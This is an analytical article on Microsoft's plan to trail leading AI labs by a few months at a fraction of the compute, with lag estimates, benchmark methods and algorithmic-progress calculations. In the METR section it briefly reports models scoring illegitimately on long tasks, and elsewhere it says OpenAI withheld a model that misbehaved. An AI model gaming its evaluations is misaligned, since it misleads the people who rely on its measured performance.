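# Microsoft's strategy of staying about six months behind the leading AI labs

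## What Microsoft released and what Nadella said

Microsoft sells other companies' AI models and also trains its own. On 17 November 2026 it released seven models, mostly cheap, specialized ones. The next day its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that it was acceptable for such models to trail the best by three to six months if they needed only 5 to 20 percent of the computing power. Business writers call a company that works this way a fast follower, meaning that it lets others open a market or prove a technology, then enters soon afterwards with a version that is cheaper or reaches more customers.

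Microsoft and the leading AI labs are each other's partners, customers and rivals. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2019, and at first relied on OpenAI's models for Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and other Microsoft office programs. Copilot now also uses models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Microsoft's own, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *AI won’t become a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI in turn agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services in a deal with Microsoft. Microsoft's own models come from Microsoft AI (MAI), a division led by Mustafa Suleyman. After MAI released an earlier set of models in June 2026, Nadella named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies Microsoft now competes with, according to 卜 in *微软CEO深度访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview.

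A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, so the group changes every few months. Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers usually charge by the token. This pricing matters more now that companies run agents, which are models that work through a long task on their own in many steps and use tokens at every step. People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

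Developers create a model by training it, which means feeding it text and practice tasks and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of the training cost comes before release and doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Running the model is a separate expense that grows with each request. Some developers publish a finished model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt without repeating the original training.

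### The Ignite release

Microsoft presented the seven models at Ignite, its yearly conference for business customers and technical staff. *Microsoft*, a short news item in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, lists all seven. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) describes what the coding and decision models are for, and Microsoft's website has a one-line description of most of the others.

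- MAI Code 2 takes on demanding programming work, including tasks that an agent carries out over many steps.
- MAI Code 2 Flash handles everyday programming in large volumes, at lower cost.
- MAI Cyber 2 Flash is for defending software against attack, across whole codebases at a time.
- MAI Image 2.7 generates images from written descriptions.
- MAI Realtime 1 holds spoken conversations, with speech going in and speech coming out.
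- Dragon Copilot Transcribe turns speech into text for Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for doctors and nurses.
- Decision 1.1 chooses among set options inside other software, for instance to classify a message or decide where a request should go.

Decision 1.1 differs from the other models. A general language model asked to sort a message into one of five categories may reason at length first, and the customer pays for all of that reasoning. Decision 1.1 quickly picks from the options it has and attaches a calibrated confidence score, which means that about 90 percent of the answers scored at 90 percent turn out right. When the score is low, the application can hand the case to a person or a larger model. Dotson reports that Microsoft built Decision 1.1 on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Google had therefore already paid for much of the training. By contrast, 卜 reports that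 Microsoft built the MAI models of June from scratch and advertised their "clean lineage".

The phrase "Microsoft's own models" covers models made in at least two ways, which differ greatly in cost. This difference affects any claim about how much computing power Microsoft needs.

The seven releases at Ignite did not include a new version of MAI Thinking 1, which Microsoft's website offers for expert reasoning on complex problems and which is the closest thing in its range to a general-purpose frontier model. All seven were specialized models, and it isn't obvious what a lag of some months means for a transcription model, which has its own competitors and its own state of the art. Microsoft also doesn't accept that all seven trail. In its announcement of the release, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI claims a first place for its image model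 and, on one benchmark, better quality from its security model than from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The DealBook remark

Nadella made the remark at the DealBook Summit, a conference that The New York Times holds in New York. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) dates his interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin to Wednesday, 18 November. Much of the conversation was about other things. Outlook, Microsoft's email service, had recently gone down, and Nadella expected more such failures because AI tools now find software flaws faster than companies can safely test the repairs. He also said that models whose reasoning people cannot read should be banned. Constantin's opening summary adds that Microsoft can trail the frontier with far less computing power, but gives no figures.

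The figures come from an item that Monitor published on 27 November. Monitor reports Nadella as saying that Microsoft's models deliberately trail the competition by three to six months because they are much cheaper, and that he finds this an acceptable trade-off as long as Microsoft can create them with 5 to 20 percent of the computing power that the most capable models need. The item paraphrases Nadella's English in Slovenian and does not quote him directly, so some important words may be Monitor's own. One of these is "deliberately", since Nadella may have said only that a lag of three to six months is tolerable, not that anyone aimed for it. The paraphrase also leaves unclear whether the range describes where Microsoft's models stand, a target, or the longest lag Nadella would accept.

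Monitor then goes further, writing that Microsoft sees no added value in developing still better models because that would cost too much. This reads more like Monitor's own conclusion from Nadella's point about results per dollar than something he said. Such a statement would have been a much bigger announcement than the one about the lag, and it would be hard to square with Microsoft's release of seven models the day before.

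Other reports from the same fortnight overlap with this one less than their headlines suggest. Decrypt's article dates from 17 November, the day before the interview, so it cannot be a source for what Nadella said there. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) appeared on DevOps.com on 19 November, after the interview, but it is about the conference. Its summary describes a bet that software teams need affordable models for specific tasks more than they need frontier performance on every coding job. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions a lag, which is a separate idea, because how far a model trails the leaders does not determine whether it is good enough for a particular job.

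On 26 November, the French technology site Clubic published *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient* (Claessens, 2026). According to its headline, Microsoft sees no drawback in being six months behind its competitors, the lag usually cited for the strategy. Six months is the top of the range that Monitor printed a day later, so someone who read only the French headline would mistake the maximum lag for the usual one. In Claessens's summary, Nadella also prefers less advanced models if they cost a fraction of the price of rival ones, while in Monitor the fraction is of computing power.

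### Training or running

Nadella's claim could be about training models or running them, and a saving in one doesn't imply a saving in the other. He may have meant that Microsoft can train a model nearly as good as the leaders' with a fifth to a twentieth of the computing power, or that its models cost a fifth to a twentieth as much to use.

A common rule of thumb for language models shows why. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Running the finished model takes roughly 2 × *N* operations for each token it handles. Suppose a follower wants to train with a tenth of a leader's computing power. It could keep the model the same size and use a tenth of the data, in which case *N* has not changed and the model costs exactly as much to run as the leader's. Or it could shrink both the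 model and the data by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The model would then cost about a third as much to run, still nowhere near a tenth. (The rule is crude, and it leaves out a good deal of how developers now train models, but the general point survives.)

Training is the more likely meaning. Monitor's verb is *ustvarijo*, "create", which would be an odd way to describe answering a customer's request. The item also ends by saying that Microsoft trains its models more slowly, which makes the training cheaper. A similar claim from a month earlier, in October, also concerned making a model. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026), published on an investment website, reported that Suleyman had told staff about a quietly trained model that outperformed OpenAI's flagship and had taken a quarter of the computing power. A quarter is slightly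 outside Nadella's range, and Suleyman was claiming a lead over OpenAI, while Nadella acknowledged being behind the field. But their figures are for the same thing if both men were talking about training.

In the Ignite announcement, published the day before Nadella spoke, Microsoft AI prices one of its coding models at 5 percent of Anthropic's price and the other at 20 percent. These match the two ends of Nadella's range, but they are prices for using a model, not training one. The match may be a coincidence, since 5 and 20 are round numbers. Nadella may also have had the price comparison in mind, with the figures changing meaning as his remarks passed from New York to Ljubljana. The interpretation that he meant training rests on one translated verb and a closing line, which is enough to prefer it but not to base much on it.

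Whichever he meant, the Ignite figures don't show whether Microsoft saved money on training. Microsoft AI's announcement compares prices and the cost of completing a task, and a company can charge little for a model that was expensive to create.

### The best models in the world

The Ignite announcement opens with a mission to build "the very best models in the world" for customers and keep every developer and business "at the frontier of capability". One day later, Nadella accepted a lag of three to six months behind the leading AI labs.

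The tension already appears in the announcement's second sentence, which says that customers' spending on tokens is soaring and that they also want models cheap enough to run agents day and night. The word "also" makes the cheap model an addition to the best one, whereas at DealBook it seemed to be a substitute.

Microsoft AI had sounded even more ambitious in June. In *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of the division's keynote at a developer conference, the speaker says that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown a trillion-fold in fifteen years and will grow another thousandfold in the next few. The speaker adds that "intelligence is now a function of compute", meaning computing power. The division's goal was state-of-the-art AI designed to serve people, which it called "Humanist Superintelligence".

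Nadella put the lag at three to six months, which looks too short if that keynote's figure is taken at face value. A trillion-fold increase in fifteen years averages about 6.3-fold a year. At that pace, a developer training with a fifth of the leaders' computing power is using what they used about ten months earlier, and one training with a twentieth is nearly twenty months behind. The growth rate is only a long-run average, and the comparison assumes Nadella was talking about training. But the mismatch is large enough that either something other than computing power makes up the difference, such as better methods or help from work the leaders have already done, or the lag is longer than he said.

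Half of the mission is compatible with staying behind the leading labs. Microsoft can keep its customers at the frontier by selling them frontier models that other companies trained. Monitor reports that Nadella made a related point, that Copilot can already use ChatGPT or Claude as well as Microsoft's own models. The other half, building the best models, is harder to reconcile with the lag. It may be a long-term aim, while the lag describes the present. Suleyman had argued for staying slightly behind the leaders as early as 2025, though, so the remark at DealBook was not a slip.

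Nadella returned to the subject on 6 December in a LinkedIn essay, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence". Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, summarises the frontiers as building intelligence and building *with* it. Most of the essay is about the second, which Nadella calls the cost-to-outcome frontier, meaning the best results a company can get at each level of spending on AI. He thinks today's models are already capable enough for much everyday office work, so a company should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing one. He borrows the reasoning from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings in less than the one before. Microsoft could lead the world on the second frontier with models that trail on the first, but its announcement at Ignite had promised the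 best models too.

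## What it means to be six months behind

Nadella's three to six months is a difference between two dates. A follower's lag is the date on which it reaches some level of capability minus the date on which a leader first reached the same level. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this rule to open-weight models. For a model with score *S*, it comes to:

lag = follower's release date − earliest date on which any proprietary model scored *S* or more

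A follower's lag counts from the date the first leading lab passed a given score. If three leading labs pass it in January, March and May, a follower that passes it in June is five months behind, even though the lab it most resembles passed it in May.

A lag in time is different from a gap in score on a particular day. On 17 June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 51 points on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined score for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. GLM-5.2 reached that level 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did, which is the lag. The best model on 17 June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 60 points, so the gap was 9 points. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how fast the leaders improved in between.

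A much lower price also doesn't mean that a model is far behind. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper relative of its top model, GPT-6 Astra. In a review published that day, Artificial Analysis scored Sol one point below Astra and put its cost at $0.72 per task, less than a quarter of Astra's $3.26. Artificial Analysis had first evaluated Astra on 3 September, so Sol trailed it by only a few weeks.

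### One scale for many benchmarks

Measuring how many months one model is behind another requires scores from both on the same test, but models released a year or two apart often have no test in common. Testers move on to harder tasks once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, because further improvement then barely changes the score.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability *c*, and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a steepness *k*, and assumed that

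expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*c* − *d*)))

A model whose capability *c* equals the benchmark's difficulty *d* should score 50 percent. As capability rises above that, the score climbs towards 100 percent along an S-shaped curve, which is steeper when *k* is larger. A computer then looks for the values of *c*, *d* and *k* that best fit all the known scores at once. This can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't rely on any assumption about how fast AI improves.

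The research organization Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

A model's lag is the time between the release of the first closed model with a higher ECI and its own release. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag is five months. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model scored 6.1 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points. The lag was still five months, because it depends only on the release dates of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

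The leaders' best score rises in steps, so a small difference in a model's score can change its lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 with an ECI of 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00, which by the definition put it eight months behind. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and the first closed model ahead of it would have been Gemini 3 Pro. Its lag would then have fallen to 4.6 months with no change in its usefulness.

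Measurement error is an even bigger problem. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that interval, the model was more than eight months behind; at the top, it was ahead of every closed model on the market. Some of this error is common to all the models and cancels in comparisons, so the true uncertainty is smaller. But it is still a matter of months, which makes it hard to test a claimed lag of "three to six" months.

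### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are a good comparison for Microsoft because their developers are mostly followers too, and outsiders can run and test the models without permission. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average, or about 7 ECI points. Its update at the end of May 2026, which covers the period since January, puts the gap at four months and 8 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening.

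Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, comes close to Nadella's description of a follower. Its ECI is just under GPT-5's, and it arrived 5.7 months later. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about 9 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. Both figures fall inside Nadella's ranges, although Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

More recent estimates cover single fields and show longer lags. Epoch AI's research summary *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of furniture assembly.

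The choice of tests can also greatly change how far behind a follower appears, and the gap may look much larger on new private tests than on older public ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Most of the new index relies on private questions or answers, which developers can't train on or tune for. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version of a test on which graders decide whether a software project would accept a model's code, had a similar effect. The model SWE-2 was 4.6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and 21.6 points behind on version 2.0.

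The best models that anybody can download trail the leading labs by an estimated four months in general, though the gap may be six or seven months on harder or less familiar work. If Microsoft really trails by three to six months, the range Nadella gave, its models are about level with those downloadable models.

### Dating MAI Code 2

Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) is dated 17 November. The two models Microsoft chose for comparison were then about two months old. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Aleinikov (2026) reports in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* that MAI Code 2 averaged 63.2 percent on Microsoft's own coding tests, compared with 64.1 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 65.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

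Subtracting the dates gives a gap of eight weeks from Opus 5.5 and seven from GPT-6.1 Sol. Eight weeks is a minimum, because a leading lab had passed 63.2 percent by 22 September and may have done so earlier. The gap therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft is only two months behind, or that it is ahead of Nadella's schedule.

It was probably much earlier, because neither model was the first at its level. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model performs like Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5.1 had come out a few weeks before (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says that model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, which was eleven weeks old when MAI Code 2 appeared. Artificial Analysis published its first articles on Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. If Opus 5 would also have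 averaged 63.2 percent on Microsoft's tests, the lag is nearly four months, but Aleinikov gives no average for it or for any other model from before September.

Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 complex programming tasks, allows a comparison with an older model. MAI Code 2 completed 84.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 88.8 percent when OpenAI introduced it in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) dates the first limited release to 26 June, which puts MAI Code 2 at least 4.7 months behind on this test. The comparison is shaky, though, because Microsoft ran its models through GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Under those conditions Opus 5.5 scored only 78.7 percent, ten points less than OpenAI's older model had scored in June, and part of that difference probably comes from the software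 around the models.

Suleyman has offered another way to date Microsoft's progress. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs report their models' log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). According to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026), Suleyman replied the same day, saying that MAI-2 Base, a model Microsoft had trained in-house, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test. He called this "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. (A base model is what a lab has after the first long stage of training, before it teaches the model to follow instructions and work as an agent.) Suleyman's reply came 4.9 months after the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is only a rough estimate of the gap, because both labs must have finished their base models some time before those dates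 and "in the same ballpark" is a loose comparison.

Microsoft's general reasoning model fits the same pattern. In June, Microsoft claimed that MAI Thinking 1 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026). Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 four months earlier, on 5 February. Four months is a generous estimate of the gap, because Pritchard (2026), in *Microsoft MAI vs Claude*, found that Microsoft's model led on only one of four benchmarks, a mathematics contest, and trailed on the coding and computer-use tests.

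| Microsoft's model and the test | Leader's model | Leader's date | Microsoft's date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Thinking 1, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | early June | about 4 months |
| MAI Code 2, average of coding tests | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 17 November | 1.6 months |
| MAI Code 2, average of coding tests | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 17 November | 1.8 months |
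| MAI Code 2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 17 November | 4.7 months |
| MAI-2 Base, log-perplexity | base model of GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 22 November | 4.9 months |

These dates support a lag of at least two months and more likely four or five, which is within Nadella's range. The evidence is thin, because Microsoft or its competitors produced every score, and Aleinikov noted on 19 November that Artificial Analysis had not yet listed MAI Code 2. Microsoft also used old versions of two tests. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Artificial Analysis was already using 4.0, and FrontierCode 1.1 although Cognition had released the harder 2.0 in October. The trailing models fell further behind on FrontierCode 2.0.

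When the leading labs release newer models, this lag stays the same but the gap in score widens. Aleinikov puts Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61 points on the Intelligence Index, three more than Opus 5.5 had when it led in October. Someone choosing a model today may care less about the lag at release than about how long ago the leaders reached the model's level, which grows every day until Microsoft replaces the model. Microsoft's two big releases of 2026 came about five and a half months apart. A model that is four months behind at release and stays in service that long ends up nine and a half months behind, and averages nearly seven. "Three to six months" could describe the lag at release or over the whole period of use, which would be very different for a customer.

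### Models that lead on one test and trail on others

A single figure for the lag assumes that one model is consistently ahead of another, which is often false for specialized models. MAI Code 2 beats Opus 5.5 on two of Microsoft's coding tests and loses to it by 14 points on another, so it is not behind on some programming work and is behind by an unknown length of time on the rest. Results for Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 were even more mixed in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 wins for K3 over Claude Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Claude Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

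Independent rankings also show that Microsoft can lag in one task and not in another, even with the same image model in the same month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1 in image editing* (2026) reports that in August Artificial Analysis ranked MAI-Image-2.5-Pro first for editing images and seventh for generating them from text.

An average over many tests can hide a long lag on some tasks behind strong results on others. Epoch AI's separate estimate for cyber capabilities is more informative because it covers a specific kind of work. Nadella's remark about being three to six months behind is incomplete because he didn't specify the kind of work. Nobody has published a lag for transcription or for the kind of choices that Decision 1.1 makes.

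### Models the labs keep back

All of these lags are based on public release dates, but labs also have unreleased models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, it was holding back the larger GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had misbehaved, according to Schenck's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure compares open-weight models with what the closed labs have published, and that those labs develop capabilities well before release.

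The correction is simple to write down, though hard to fill in:

real lag = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

If the public lag is four months, but the leader held its model for three months before release and the follower held its own for one, the follower is six months behind in what it can build. If both hold models back equally long, the public lag is accurate. Microsoft also has unreleased models, including the one Suleyman described to staff in October, so the public lag could overstate or understate the real one. The leaders probably wait longer, because their strongest models raise the most safety concerns, so the public lag probably understates the real one.

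Even the public release date can be unclear. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only in a limited preview, and The Decoder described access as government-controlled. Counting from the day most customers could use the model would shorten Microsoft's lag by the length of the restrictions. That later date is the fair one for a customer deciding what to buy, but judging how close Microsoft's researchers are to OpenAI's requires knowing when OpenAI had a working model, which outsiders rarely do.

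### When progress speeds up

How much the leading labs improve in six months varies. The nonprofit METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures progress by the length of task an agent can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may well need only a few minutes to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

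Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a lag corresponds to a ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If horizons double every four months, a six-month lag is one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8. If they double every two months, the same lag is three doublings, or a factor of 8. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit to models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 104 to 158 days. At that rate, a six-month lag is a factor of about 2.7, or between 2.2 and 3.4 across the interval. The table also includes the seven-month doubling time that was the usual estimate in early 2025.

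| Doubling time | Ratio after 3 months | Ratio after 6 months | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 16 hours and the lag is 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8.8 hours |
| 129 days | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6 hours |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.7 hours |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 2 hours |

The current doubling time may be longer or shorter than 129 days. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by the spring of 2026, so the fit has little reliable data on the most recent progress. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes because the model had got its score illegitimately. Counting such runs as successes inflates the longest horizons and makes the doubling time look shorter than it is.

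A follower that wants to stay equally close in capability therefore has to shorten its lag whenever the leaders speed up. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, Microsoft would need to be three months behind to have the same relative horizon it had at six. Nadella's range of three to six months would then be as large a handicap as six to twelve months had been.

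## Why following can cost less than leading

Nadella's strategy keeps Microsoft three to six months behind the leading labs and is supposed to save 80 to 95 percent of the computing power. A developer that waits can usually train an equally capable model for less than the first lab paid, because methods improve in the meantime. But by the usual estimate of how fast methods improve, waiting a few months saves much less than 80 percent, so Microsoft would need other savings too.

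### What waiting saves

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, the computing power used to create a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's capability scale, estimates its speed from a simple equation:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much additional compute helps, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The fitted values are 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which gives a factor of about 6. A follower that matches a leader's model some months later therefore needs this share of the leader's compute:

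share = 6^(−months ÷ 12)

Waiting three months leaves 64 percent of the cost, and waiting six months leaves 41 percent. Waiting alone takes about 11 months to bring the cost down to 20 percent and about 20 months to bring it down to 5 percent. With a six-month lag, Microsoft would also have to cut the remaining compute by a factor of 2 to reach 20 percent, or 8 to reach 5 percent. With a three-month lag, it would have to cut the remaining compute by a factor of between 3 and 13.

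The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimating *k* requires several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and the paper had only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. They give annual factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 (no progress) to 50. A separate calculation using only the models with the best methods at each date gives about 9.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Months to reach 20% | Months to reach 5% |
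|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (LLaMA 2) | 71% | 50% | 13.9 | 25.9 |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 64% | 41% | 10.8 | 20.1 |
| 9-fold (best methods only) | 58% | 33% | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| 20-fold (LLaMA 3.1) | 47% | 22% | 6.4 | 12.0 |

A six-month follower gets close to 20 percent only at the 20-fold rate. That rate is also the least trustworthy of the four, because there is no obvious reason why LLaMA 3.1 gave such a different result. Reaching 5 percent in six months would require a 400-fold fall every year, far outside the paper's range.

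These estimates come from models released up to 2025, and progress may have sped up since. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the years before. Progress on measures of what the models can do didn't speed up nearly as much. Loss also falls when a lab uses more compute, so METR's figure can't replace the sixfold estimate.

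The saving looks bigger if the follower is compared with the leaders' newest models rather than the older ones it has matched. Monitor reports that Nadella compared Microsoft with "the most capable models", which suggests the newest. Microsoft AI's keynote in June implied that the leaders' training compute grows about 6.3-fold a year. Combined with sixfold annual progress in methods, that makes a factor of 38 a year, so a model six months behind would need only 16 percent of the newest model's compute. That is within Nadella's range without any other saving. But it stays within that range only if the leaders' compute keeps growing at least 4.2-fold a year, which Anthropic's recent disclosures make doubtful.

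### Experiments and borrowed designs

Waiting helps only if the follower learns the better methods, and finding them is expensive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers proposing ideas and computers testing them, and uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

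By this formula, a lab with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would improve its methods at about 35 percent of the leader's speed. It would fall further and further behind if it relied only on its own discoveries, so a follower keeps up by using what others have already found.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on its general reasoning model, credits many parts of the design to other organizations. The model follows Google's Gemma 3 in repeating a pattern of five layers that use only nearby text and one that uses all of it, which reduces computation considerably on long documents. It also uses Nvidia's method of compressing the data that passes between parts of the model and OpenAI's published scheme for splitting text into tokens.

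Microsoft still had to run its own experiments. It designed a ladder of eight model sizes and tested changes at several of them, because an idea that helps a small model often helps a larger one less. In one test, Microsoft's layout reached the same quality as a common alternative with 94 percent as many operations but in only 73 percent of the time. A lab with different hardware might not have found the same difference in time, so Microsoft couldn't have relied on another lab's result.

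Skipping an experiment lowers research costs but not the compute needed for the final training run. Nadella may or may not have been counting those research costs. If he meant the final run alone, other labs' experiments help Microsoft only by giving it a more efficient design.

Followers also train on a smaller scale, where some of the leaders' methods may work less well. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with training compute. In its hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. On those numbers, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose a little under a quarter of the technique's advantage. The sixfold estimate leaves out this effect because it uses the same rate of progress at every scale.

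Microsoft describes a pattern in which benefits often shrink with scale, while Davidson describes the reverse. Both can be true. A leading lab presumably drops the ideas whose benefits shrink and keeps the ones whose benefits grow, so its methods will suit its own scale better than they suit a follower's.

### Smaller and narrower models

Making a model smaller can reduce training compute more than waiting several months does. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule of thumb, a model with a seventh of the parameters needs a seventh of the compute to train on the same amount of text. Microsoft's larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* counts only their active parameters. MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion. MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model that Microsoft released alongside it, has 5 billion, according to Microsoft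 AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*. For the same amount of text, this difference alone reduces compute by a factor of 7, nearly the factor of 8 that Microsoft needs at six months.

A narrow model can also be the starting point for another one. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes training MAI-Code-1-Flash further on spreadsheet work, without repeating the expensive first stage. It reports that the resulting model matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks.

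Nadella's figures are easy to believe for a specialized model but much harder to believe for a general one, because OpenAI's training spending also gave GPT-5.6 many abilities besides spreadsheets. Matching it on common Excel tasks with a small fraction of the compute doesn't show that Microsoft could train a general model six months behind the leaders for the same fraction.

Microsoft also spends some of the saving on making its models cheaper to run. For any amount of training compute, some balance of model size and data produces the best model. Microsoft AI estimates this balance at roughly 100 to 200 training tokens per active parameter for its designs, but typically uses 500 to 1,000 in its main runs. MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on about 970. Reaching the same quality with a larger model and less data would take less training compute, but the smaller model costs less to run on each request.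 Leading labs face the same choice, so the practice may not change Microsoft's position relative to theirs.

### Distillation and clean data

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text, which shows only the word the writer used. Even from finished answers alone, the student can learn solutions that the teacher needed long trial and error to find. A follower can therefore skip much of the reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, that a leading lab must do because it has no stronger model to copy.

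*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its estimate of algorithmic progress because the compute used to train the teacher model would make the result harder to interpret. Any saving from distillation is therefore in addition to what a follower gains by waiting.

Microsoft says it gave up this saving for the models it released in June. Nadella told a class at Stanford that the models had a clean data lineage, meaning that all their training data had a known and legitimate origin, and that they were trained without synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. 许 reports his remarks in *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路*.

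According to its technical report, MAI-Thinking-1 learned from 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human text in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The developers used no synthetic data at that stage and tried to filter out AI-written web pages. They also ruled out distillation from other companies' models at every stage, so MAI-Thinking-1 began reinforcement learning without having seen any examples of written-out reasoning. They argue that a model acquires intelligence faster by imitation, but is then harder to steer and less robust over long further training.

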